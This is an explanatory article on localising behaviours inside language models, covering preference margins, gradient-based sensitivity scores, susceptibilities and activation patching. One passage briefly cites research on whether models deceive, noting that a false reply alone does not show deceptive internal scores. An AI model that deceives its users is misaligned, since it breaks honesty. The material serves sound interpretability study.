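# Finding which parts of a language model drive a behaviour: parameter-sensitivity analysis and what it can show

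## The model, its parts and the preference being measured

Localisation, in research on neural networks, is the search for the parts of a network that matter for a chosen behaviour. A researcher might want to know which layers of a language model influence its choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, in order to monitor that choice, change it, or find out how training produced it. Parameter-sensitivity analysis is one family of localisation methods. The researcher picks a prompt and two possible answers, expresses the model's preference between them as a single number, and measures how strongly that number responds to small changes in each part of the model. The result ranks the parts but does not explain how they produce the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define localisation as finding which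 parts matter, leaving aside what those parts compute.

### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a longer text is the first token's probability times the second's given the first, and so on through the last token.

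A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes from a particular prompt, so they change with the prompt. Some localisation methods change weights slightly and others overwrite activations. A finding about weights does not necessarily hold for activations, or the reverse.

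Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same basic design. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a shared communication channel. Every part of the model reads the current stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the stream.

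A standard layer makes two such additions, the first through its attention heads. Each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, mixes the information at those positions according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the current stream. This is how a word early in the prompt can affect an answer at the end. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward network") makes the second addition and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the stream's size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "neuron" only for the individual values that come out of the nonlinear function. A component is any part that a researcher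 can score separately, whether a layer, a head, an MLP block or a neuron.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers with 32 attention heads each for Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That makes 1,152 heads and 36 MLP blocks, not counting individual neurons. Each layer has 8 sets of key and value weights, each shared by four heads, so anyone who scores heads by their weights has to decide how to count the shared weights.

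Some current models differ from this design. Two of the Qwen3 models replace the single MLP block with 128 "experts" per layer and activate 8 of them for each token, so the weights of the other 120 have no effect for that token. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a Qwen3.5 design in which only one layer in four uses full attention. The other three are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier position. A list of "important attention heads" therefore means something different in such a model than in one that uses full attention in every layer.

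After the last layer the model multiplies the final residual stream by one more matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u)

where z_t is the logit of token t and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since the residual stream is a sum of what the components added, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues write it out with one term per head, one per MLP block and one for the original token. (A normalisation step rescales the stream before this, so the shares are exact only if one holds the scaling fixed.) It therefore makes sense to ask how much a component adds to one answer over another, although its full effect also includes whatever later components do with its output.

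### The preference margin

Call the two answers a and b. The preference margin is

m = log p(a | prompt) − log p(b | prompt)

with natural logarithms. If the model gives a a probability of 0.6 and b a probability of 0.2, the margin is log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, about 1.10. A margin of zero means that the answers are equally probable, and a negative margin means that b is ahead. "Preference" here implies no wish or feeling; it means that one answer has more probability than the other.

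When each answer is one token, the softmax denominator appears in both terms and cancels, leaving m = z_a − z_b. Researchers therefore often call m the logit difference, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that it equals the log-odds between the two answers.

Tracking p(a) alone is not enough, because many things raise p(a) without favouring a over b. In a prompt where John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the fitting next word is "Mary", but some components make any name more likely. If such a component adds 1 to both logits in the example above, the probabilities rise from 0.6 and 0.2 to about 0.69 and 0.23. A search on p(a) would record a gain of nine percentage points, even though the margin between the logits stays at log 3.

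Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a further reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Components act by adding to logits, and the same addition can change a probability a lot or very little. Adding 2 to one logit raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but raises 0.001 only to about 0.007. The choice between logits and probabilities can therefore change what a search finds. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The experiment used activation patching, which replaces a component's internal output with its value from another run and measures the change in the answer. The MLP blocks had 4.33 times as much effect at the last token of the subject's name as at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. With a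 second way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the choice of measure changed which position appeared to matter more.

The margin depends only on the probabilities of a and b, so probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 1.10, even though other answers hold more than 99% of the probability. The margin can also rise when a becomes less likely, if b falls by a larger factor. Suppose a starts at 0.05 and b at 0.9, giving a margin of −2.89. A crude intervention that damages the model's output might reduce them to 0.01 and 0.02, which raises the margin by 2.2 although a is less likely than before. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case and advise looking at each answer's log-probability as well.

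Some irrelevant effects still change the margin. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, used to find the components that hold facts about animals. Components that simply favour common words also move the margin if one animal's name is more common than the other's. No change to the formula would fix this, but adding matching prompts that ask which animal is *smaller* makes the word-frequency effect cancel on average.

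### Answers of more than one token

The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) use "preference margin" for the difference between two such sums, one for a grammatical sentence and one for an ungrammatical sentence. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) observe that short answers have an advantage, because no log-probability is above zero and every extra token therefore lowers the sum.

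Which of two answers a model prefers can depend on whether their log-probabilities are summed or averaged over tokens. For example, a one-token answer with probability 0.3 has a log-probability of −1.20, and a four-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7 has a summed log-probability of −1.43. The sum favours the short answer by 0.22. Dividing by the number of tokens favours the long answer, −0.36 against −1.20.

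The sum is the true log-probability of that exact string, but it may not be the quantity of interest when one idea can be worded many ways. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) uses the mean per token to reduce the advantage of short answers. Qian and colleagues also test dividing by the number of characters, and subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common in general. With any of these corrections, the difference between the two answers' scores is no longer their log-odds, so a difference of 1.10 no longer means odds of three to one.

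Many researchers avoid the length problem by listing the options in the prompt and comparing single letters, A against B. But models are also biased towards particular letters whatever the option says, according to earlier work summarised in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026). Changing the format can also raise one model's score and lower another's. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) scored several models on the ARC Challenge science questions in both ways. Mistral-7B got 50.1% right when they scored the text of the answers and 72.4% with lettered options, while GPT-NeoX-20B dropped from 38.0% to 26.6%.

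### A behaviour is its prompts and its two answers

A measurement of "the model's preference for Python" is a number for particular prompts and answers, not a general fact about the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour in this limited way, as input-output pairs on a specific dataset, and they caution that an explanation that holds on one dataset generally does not hold on another.

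Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, show how much the choice of prompts can change the result. They asked whether a small group of components is responsible for code models' tendency to write Python. Their score is the total probability (not log probability) of tokens that open Rust, C# or PHP code, minus the total for tokens that open Python code. They compared this score between matched prompts in two languages. On 64 hand-built pairs, each ending just where the model must commit to a language, the scores differed by about 1.6, out of a possible 2. On 128 pairs of naturally occurring code, the same measurement on the same models gave a difference of about 0.01.

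The models still had the preference, but natural snippets rarely end where the next token would be a keyword that marks the language, so the models put hardly any probability on either set of tokens. A log margin might have stayed large, because the ratio between two probabilities can be large even when both are tiny, though it is debatable whether that would be a better measure. On the natural code, no intervention changed the score, and no group of components outperformed random groups of the same size. A researcher who used only these prompts could have concluded that there was nothing to localise.

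A model may use different methods on prompts that look like the same task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco and Rohr, 2026) traced how models solve the John-and-Mary kind of sentence, prompt by prompt. The resulting groups of components formed distinct clusters according to how the sentence was built. Attention heads received different signals in different clusters, which corresponded to different ways of picking out the right name. An average over all the prompts would blend these methods together. Every localisation is therefore relative to a prompt set and a pair of answers, and a claim that omits them overstates the evidence.

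### Scored preference and generated answer

The margin comes from the model's scores, not from the text a user sees. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes how the tokens so far determine the model's internal state, the state determines the scores, and a separate procedure selects a token. If that procedure samples at random in proportion to the probabilities, the model with 0.6 on a and 0.2 on b will output b one time in five. This matters for claims that models deceive, which are Shkolnikov's subject, because a single false reply does not show that the scores favoured the falsehood.

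Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, but the first-token probabilities can still differ from the answer the model writes. A chat model asked to choose between A and B may well start its reply with "My answer is", so the probabilities of A and B at the first position describe a reply it was not going to give. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers and found them badly mismatched in instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests.

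Later work at larger scale supports this. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, simulated 32 million survey answers with ten models and eight ways of getting answers from them. On three surveys of how people voted, making the model write out one of the permitted options matched the human respondents better than first-token probabilities did, by 0.15 to 0.24 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. On a fourth survey, about social change, the gain was not significant.

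A component can move the margin without changing the model's answer. When Kumar and colleagues intervened inside their models to push them towards another language, the score moved well before the most likely next token did, and that token switched in only 9 of 45 settings. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026), a study of how models pick a number between 1 and 30, likewise reports a prompt on which the log-odds shifted while the answer stayed 17. The margin is still better for localisation than a count of changed answers, because it registers partial effects that the count would miss. Generated text is needed to check whether the behaviour itself changes.

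### Four more terms and five claims

The gradient of the margin is the list of its slopes, one for each weight or activation. If the slope for a weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the margin by about 0.002. A single backward pass through the model computes all the slopes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a prompt concerns the near or the distant future, from the model's activations.

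Steering shifts a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Qwen3-4B towards long-term options. This raised their preference score by 1.22, which multiplies the odds by exp(1.22), or about 3.39. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, which makes a lasting change to its weights.

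With these tools a researcher can say "this component matters for the behaviour" and mean any of several things. Hardy and Padó give a taste of how far apart the meanings can lie. They suppressed internal signals that were stronger on ungrammatical sentences, and ungrammatical sentences duly became more probable, but in most cases grammatical sentences shifted as well. The signals had an effect on the margin without being dedicated detectors of bad grammar. Five claims need separate evidence:

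- Sensitivity: the margin changes fast when the component's weights change very slightly.
- Contribution: the margin changes when someone removes or replaces the component's output.
- Origin: training wrote the behaviour into this component.
- Control: this component is the place to intervene in order to change the behaviour.
- Storage: the component holds the information that makes up the concept or fact, beyond influencing its expression.

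## Sensitivity: how far small weight changes move the preference

Of the five claims, sensitivity takes the least computation to test. It requires one backward pass, whereas changing the weights one at a time in a 4-billion-weight model would require about 4 billion runs per prompt.

### From prompts to a ranking

1. Choose prompts that call for the behaviour, often in matched pairs that differ in one detail, and two answers a and b for each. The labels need a fixed meaning, for example a for the larger, later reward every time.
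2. Run the model on a prompt and compute the margin m.
3. Run the backward pass to get the slope ∂m/∂w at every weight w.
4. Combine the slopes inside each component into one score.
5. Average over the prompts.
6. Sort the components by score.

The prompts and answers determine the slopes, but the analyst must still choose how to combine them and how to average them, and either choice can reverse the ranking. Attribution patching, covered in the next section, also uses a backward pass but takes slopes with respect to activations instead of weights.

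### Turning slopes into a score

Write g for the slope at a weight w, and n for the number of weights in the component. Researchers mostly use four scores.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | √(Σ g²) | Largest change in m per unit of movement in the weights |
| Norm per parameter | √(Σ g² / n) | Typical slope of a single weight |
| Weight times gradient | Σ w·g, with signs or as magnitudes | Estimated effect of setting weights to zero |
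| Squared gradient | Σ g², with log-probabilities in place of m | Fisher information: how fast the model's predictions change |

Ranking components by gradient norm tends to put large ones first. Suppose an attention head has 10,000 weights, an MLP block has 1,000,000, and every weight has a slope of 0.1. The head's norm is 10 and the block's is 100, even though every weight is equally sensitive. Dividing each norm by the square root of the component's number of weights gives 0.1 for both. This scaled norm is better for finding unusually sensitive weights, but the plain norm is more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune whole components.

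Weight times gradient comes from research on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) multiply each weight w by a gate c, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is deleted. Measuring the effect of closing each gate would take one run per weight, so they instead use the derivative of the loss with respect to c. At c = 1, this derivative is w·g, the weight times its gradient. They keep the weights for which w·g has the largest magnitude.

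Lee and colleagues scored weights in untrained networks by their effect on the training loss; for localisation, the margin m replaces the loss. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) adapted the score to find the weights behind a single feature in image networks. The score w·g estimates the effect of deleting a weight by extending a straight line to w = 0, so it can be far off when the relation between w and m is curved. If m = w² and w = 2, deleting the weight lowers m by 4, but w·g is 8.

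The Fisher information for a weight w is the average squared slope of the log-probability, (∂ log p(t)/∂w)², over tokens t drawn from the model's own predictions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) relates it to KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When a weight changes slightly, the divergence between the old and new predictions is about half the Fisher information times the square of the change in the weight. Fisher information counts any change in the predictions, including changes among words other than a and b, and does not show which answer gained.

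If a and b were the only possible answers, the Fisher information for a weight would be p(a)·p(b)·g², where g is the slope of the margin with respect to that weight. On a single prompt, the factor p(a)·p(b) is the same for every weight, so Fisher information and squared slope rank the weights identically. Over many prompts the rankings can differ because the factor varies between prompts. It is 0.25 when the answers are equally likely and about 0.01 at odds of 99 to 1, so the Fisher information mostly reflects prompts on which the two answers have similar probabilities.

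### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a weight has a slope of +4 on one prompt and −4 on another. Its signed average is 0, but its average magnitude is 4. A second weight with a slope of +1 on both prompts averages 1 by either method, so it ranks above the first weight under signed averaging and below it under magnitude averaging.

Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. The signed average shows how far a small change in the weight would shift the mean margin over the whole prompt set. The average magnitude shows how strongly the weight affects individual prompts, in whichever direction. Sometimes the prompts are designed so that unwanted effects cancel. For example, the matched "bigger" and "smaller" animal prompts remove the effect of word frequency only if the values keep their signs when averaged. Taking magnitudes first brings that effect back and keeps random variation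 between prompts that would otherwise average out.

The code can determine whether opposite slopes from different examples cancel, even if nobody chose this deliberately. Lee and colleagues average the loss over a batch of examples, take the slope of that average, and then take its magnitude. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, computed SNIP scores for each batch and summed them, with 256 examples per batch for some image datasets and 16 for another. Opposite slopes then cancel within a batch but not between batches, so the score depends partly on batch size.

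### The link to preference fine-tuning

Since m = log p(a) − log p(b), its gradient is the difference of two gradients:

∇m = ∇ log p(a) − ∇ log p(b)

The first term is the direction in which training on answer a would move the weights, and subtracting the second moves them away from answer b. Preference fine-tuning trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and it follows the same direction. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give the standard loss for a reward model, a model that scores answers: −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If the scores are the language model's own log-probabilities, with a as the chosen answer, the loss becomes −log σ(m). Its downhill direction is

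(1 − σ(m)) · ∇m

The factor in front changes only the length of the step. It is 0.25 when a is three times as likely as b, and close to 1 when b is much more likely than a. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for language models, measures both log-probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the model. This copy does not depend on the weights being trained, so for a single pair the step is still in the direction of ∇m.

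Under plain gradient descent, a component's share of the first small gain in the margin equals its share of the squared gradient norm, which is the sum of all squared slopes. Most language models are instead trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) analyses a simplified version of Adam in which every weight moves by the same amount and only the sign of its slope matters. A component's share of the gain then depends on the sum of the magnitudes of its slopes. For example, under plain gradient descent, a single weight with slope 2 contributes four times as much as 100 weights with slope 0.1 combined. Under the simplified Adam, it contributes one fifth as much as they do.

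Many fine-tuning runs also leave the original weights unchanged. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) aligned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by DPO and four other methods, each time training only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA). Such a run can follow only the part of the gradient that the added matrices can express. The gradient also describes the start of training. Finding where a finished run made its changes requires multiplying gradients by the actual weight changes, which is part of the question of origin.

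Sensitivity measures how much small changes to a component's weights would change the preference, which is separate from how much the component contributes to the preference now. Suppose a component adds tanh(w) to the margin, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At w = 3 it adds 0.995, and setting w to zero would remove all of that, but the slope is only about 0.01. Attention levels off in a similar way. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on the right word, small changes to the weights that direct its attention have almost no effect, even if the answer depends heavily on that head. Conversely, if the margin is m = v·w·x with x = 1, w = 5 and v = 0, the path contributes nothing to the margin, yet the slope with respect to v is 5.

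### The scaling problem

Ranking by gradients can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. In the same two-weight network, with x = 1, w = 2 and v = 3, the margin is 6. The slope at w is v·x = 3 and the slope at v is w·x = 2, so the first layer, w, ranks higher. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 gives w = 20 and v = 0.3. The margin is still 6, and the two networks agree on every other input too. But the slopes are now 0.3 at w and 20 at v, so v ranks higher.

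Putting both weights in one component doesn't help, because rescaling them still raises the norm of the pair from 3.6 to 20. Two matrices inside an attention head can be rescaled in the same way. One extracts information from earlier positions and the other writes it to the residual stream, so multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the head's output unchanged.

Weight times gradient does not change under this rescaling. In the first network it is 2 × 3 = 6 for w and 3 × 2 = 6 for v, and in the second it is 20 × 0.3 = 6 for w and 0.3 × 20 = 6 for v. However, it cannot rank the two layers because it is the same for both.

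The effect on real models depends on how uneven their scales are. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the difference between the two layers' sums of squared weights. That difference is 4 − 9 = −5 in the first network and about 400 in the second, so such training could never turn one into the other, and layers that start with similar scales would keep them. Real training takes finite steps, so the difference can change. For the simplified Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found numerically that two-layer linear networks and attention layers have no conserved quantity of this kind, except when each layer is a single number. There is therefore no guarantee that the matrices of a trained language model have comparable scales.

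Measuring changes relative to the size of the weights partly solves this problem. Ji and colleagues multiply each slope by the root-mean-square size of the weights in its matrix, which removes the effect of rescaling. In the two-weight network this gives 6 and 6 again, but for larger matrices the totals can differ between layers, because positive and negative terms don't cancel in them.

### Conservation, and its limits in transformers

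The tie at 6 is an instance of a general result. Tanaka and colleagues show that, in networks with activation functions such as ReLU, w·g has the same total over the weights that feed a neuron as over the weights that carry its output onwards. ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron's total input is s, the first total is s·∂m/∂s, and the second is the output times the slope of m with respect to the output. These are equal for ReLU because the output is either s or zero.

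Applying this across the network gives a second theorem: any minimal set of weights that cuts every path from input to output has the same total score. When the scores are computed for the margin m between two single-token answers, that total is m. In a plain network without biases, each layer is such a set, so each layer's signed scores sum to m. Summing the scores therefore cannot distinguish the layers, and averaging them ranks the layers only by size, so a layer with ten times as many weights has a tenth of the average.

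Tanaka and colleagues proved this to explain a failure in pruning. Methods such as SNIP, which delete the lowest-scoring weights across a whole network in one step, could delete the largest layer entirely and leave the network untrainable. The theorem does not hold exactly for the magnitudes of SNIP's scores, but measurements on VGG-19, an image network, showed nearly the same inverse relation to layer size.

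A transformer differs in two relevant ways. The first is that its residual connections let information bypass a block, so setting one block's weights to zero no longer cuts every path. Suppose a stream starts at 1. The first block has weights 2 and 3 and adds six times its input; the second has two weights whose product is 0.5. The stream goes from 1 to 7 to a final value of 10.5, which is the margin. Weight times gradient is now 9 for each weight in the first block and 3.5 for each weight in the second. This measure can rank the blocks, but it still gives tied scores to the weights within each block. Marcotte and colleagues found a parallel for the quantities that training conserves. A residual block has the same conservation laws as it would without the bypass, but in convolutional image networks no such law links neighbouring layers across two blocks.

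The other difference is normalisation. Kunin and colleagues show that if multiplying a set of weights by any common factor leaves the output unchanged, their signed scores must sum to zero. Tanaka and colleagues show that this holds for the weights into each neuron under batch normalisation, which is common in image networks. In most transformers, each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. Doubling the token embeddings and every weight that writes to the stream doubles the stream but leaves the normalised copies the same. The signed scores of all these weights therefore sum to zero, provided the model does not reuse its embeddings to compute the logits. If some layers have positive totals, other weights must have a negative total, so a layer's signed total depends partly on the rest of the model.

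Smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many transformers use instead of ReLU, also break the exact tie within an MLP block. In practice, weight times gradient can distinguish between layers in a transformer, but it is not a sound way to decide which of two successive matrices in a head matters more.

### Does sensitivity track the effect of removal?

Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B, an open model with 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks. The task was to close nested brackets correctly. At 154 points in training, they computed each component's Fisher information, summed over its rescaled weights, and compared it with the KL divergence caused by setting the component's output to zero.

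From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's Fisher information and changes in the effect of removing it had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after adjustment for loss, weight scale and training step. The correlation was still 0.50 when each component's Fisher information was paired with the typical removal effect across the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all components shared. This makes the 0.51 weaker support for using sensitivity as a stand-in for removal than it appears. The adjusted correlation between the levels of the two measures, rather than their changes, was only 0.15.

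Ji and colleagues also measured how fast the predictions change when the component's *output* becomes slightly stronger or weaker. This measure tracked the effect of removing the component much better than sensitivity to weights did, with correlations of 0.98 for levels and 0.97 for changes. Once they accounted for it, the weight-based measure added almost nothing. The close match is not very surprising, since removing a component means scaling its output to zero. Still, the result is direct evidence that a component's sensitivity to weight changes can differ from its contribution within one model.

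A component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in its Fisher information during training, against 44% for later parts of the model and 35% for earlier ones. A component can therefore become more sensitive because another part of the model has started to use its output. Scoring components one at a time also misses components that can stand in for each other. For the eight heads of the first layer, summed Fisher information followed the sum of the separate removal effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). These results come from a single model and an artificial task.

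### Susceptibilities

Another line of work changes the training data instead of the weights. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a component's susceptibility as the response of its expected behaviour to a small shift in that data, such as slightly more computer code or greater emphasis on one token in one context.

"Expected" needs a distribution to average over. They use a cloud of weight settings around the trained model, in which settings with low loss are more probable. For a component C, the behaviour φ_C is the increase in overall loss when C takes its weights from the cloud and the rest of the model keeps its trained weights. If h is the fraction of new data in the mix, the susceptibility is

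χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh at h = 0

where the angle brackets denote the average over the cloud, and nβ sets how strongly the cloud favours low loss. Computed directly, this would require a new cloud for each change in the data. Baker and colleagues avoid that with an identity from statistical physics:

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. One only needs to know whether the two quantities rise and fall together across the original cloud.

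Baker and colleagues sample the cloud using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise at each step and, here, a pull back towards the trained weights. Suppose three draws for a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on a particular token by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The token's loss then rises by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 more than the overall loss. These differences grow with the overall loss, so their covariance with it is positive, about 0.007, and the susceptibility is about −0.007. (The actual estimator takes one of its averages from a second set of draws, in which all the model's weights vary.) A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because disturbances that damage the model generally also damage this prediction. Baker and colleagues call this "expression" and the opposite case "suppression", and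 read the signs after subtracting each head's average over tokens.

A susceptibility can measure something that the gradient scores don't. If the draws scatter evenly around the trained weights and the overall loss is bowl-shaped there, the slope of the token's loss cancels between draws on opposite sides, so the susceptibility depends on how that loss curves.

The main experiment used a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections and built a response matrix for each layer, with one row per token and one column per head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a matrix.

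The first pattern was nearly uniform across heads and separated the ends of words from their beginnings. It explained 95.34% of the variation in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The second pattern explained only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it divided the heads into two groups, one of which was exactly the five heads that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit. This circuit continues repeated text. If "Prior Art" has appeared before, the circuit makes "Art" more likely after the next "Prior". The same division appeared in four separately trained copies of the model. A third pattern overlapped less closely with heads that help to close brackets.

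This is good evidence that the matrix contains real structure, since the calculation didn't use the earlier labels. But a researcher who didn't already know the circuit would have had to find it in a pattern that explains less than 2% of the variation. Baker and colleagues also found very little correlation between token-level susceptibilities and the loss changes from ablating heads. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities carry new information, but it also means that a large susceptibility is no evidence that removing the head would matter. The sizes of susceptibilities also don't compare well across different data shifts, because the unit of h is arbitrary.

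*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used the 16 values per token, one for each head, to map how a model of this size groups tokens. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the approach to Pythia-14M. They obtained 510 interpretable clusters from 780,000 tokens, such as exponents in mathematics or commas in lists of email addresses. Half matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a related model. The clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Because the clusters are groups of tokens, they are better evidence of which distinctions a model makes than of where it makes them.

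Cost limits the method, because each component needs its own draws. Baker and colleagues put the cost of covering all 384 heads at one checkpoint at about $2,000 for a 410-million-parameter model and $5,000 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The sampling is a more serious concern. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they pulled the weights back toward their trained values strongly enough to prevent this, the draws reflected only the pull. They were estimating a quantity related to susceptibilities, but with the same kind of sampler, so the draws used for susceptibilities may also describe models quite unlike the trained one.

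The most direct test is to use susceptibilities to choose training data and see whether the predicted change occurs. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) inverted the response matrix to find which data should strengthen or weaken a given structure. In a 3-million-parameter model, giving more weight to the tokens associated with the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Wang and colleagues then applied the idea to a 9-billion-parameter reward model that favoured long, heavily formatted answers. Retraining on reweighted data raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on cases where style pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style pointed to the right answer, as the chosen target implied. This experiment measured behaviour by the whole model's losses on benchmark questions, so it supports the calculation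 of how a model responds to data but offers no evidence about which components were responsible.

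## Contribution: what replacing a component does, and how gradients estimate it

A component's contribution is the change in the preference margin when a researcher removes or replaces its output. Measuring it exactly takes one run of the model per component, so researchers working on large models often estimate it from gradients instead.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the altered prompt differs from it in one relevant detail. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which call for "Rome" and "Paris". With Rome as answer a and Paris as answer b, the procedure is:

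1. Run the altered prompt and save the component's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the margin.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the component's output with the saved one and let every later part of the model recompute.
4. Subtract the clean margin from the new margin.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component c in the same way:

I(c) = m(clean prompt, with c set to its altered value) − m(clean prompt)

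They average I(c) over many pairs of prompts and take the size of that average as the component's contribution. If a pair has a clean margin of 3 and a patched margin of 1, the effect on that pair is −2.

The altered prompt determines what the experiment can find. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the clean sentence locates those that handle the language. A component whose output is the same on both prompts has zero effect, however important it is to the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds the components that distinguish the two people but not those that make the answer a country.

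Another method, ablation, removes a component's output and needs no second prompt. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Zero has no special meaning inside a trained model, so zero ablation can put the model into a state it never reaches on real text. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching for this reason, and because it lets researchers change one detail while holding everything else constant.

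### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

The four steps above insert an altered output into a clean run, which researchers call noising. If the behaviour breaks, the original output was necessary for it. The reverse experiment, denoising, inserts a clean output into an altered run. If the behaviour returns, that output was sufficient to restore it. The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

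Suppose two components A and B each have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. The table shows the margin for three ways of combining them.

| Margin | Clean run | Altered run | Clean run, A removed | Clean run, both removed | Altered run, A inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: 4·max(A, B) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both needed: 4·min(A, B) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
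| They add up: 2A + 2B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When either A or B is enough, removing just one leaves the margin at 4 because the other is still there. A search that removes one component at a time therefore gives each a contribution of zero, although removing both eliminates the behaviour. Inserting either one into the altered run reveals its contribution. When the model needs both, removing either one reveals its contribution, but inserting only one does not. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that noising (removal) cannot recover all the parts of an OR gate, and denoising (insertion) cannot recover all the parts of an AND gate.

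Testing for sufficiency can also overstate a late component's importance. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Inserting only the neuron's clean output restores the answer, because that output already reflects what the earlier components did. Inserting only the head's clean output does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

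### Compensation by later layers

Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help write the correct name at the end of the John-and-Mary sentences. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads, identified as backups in earlier research, make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

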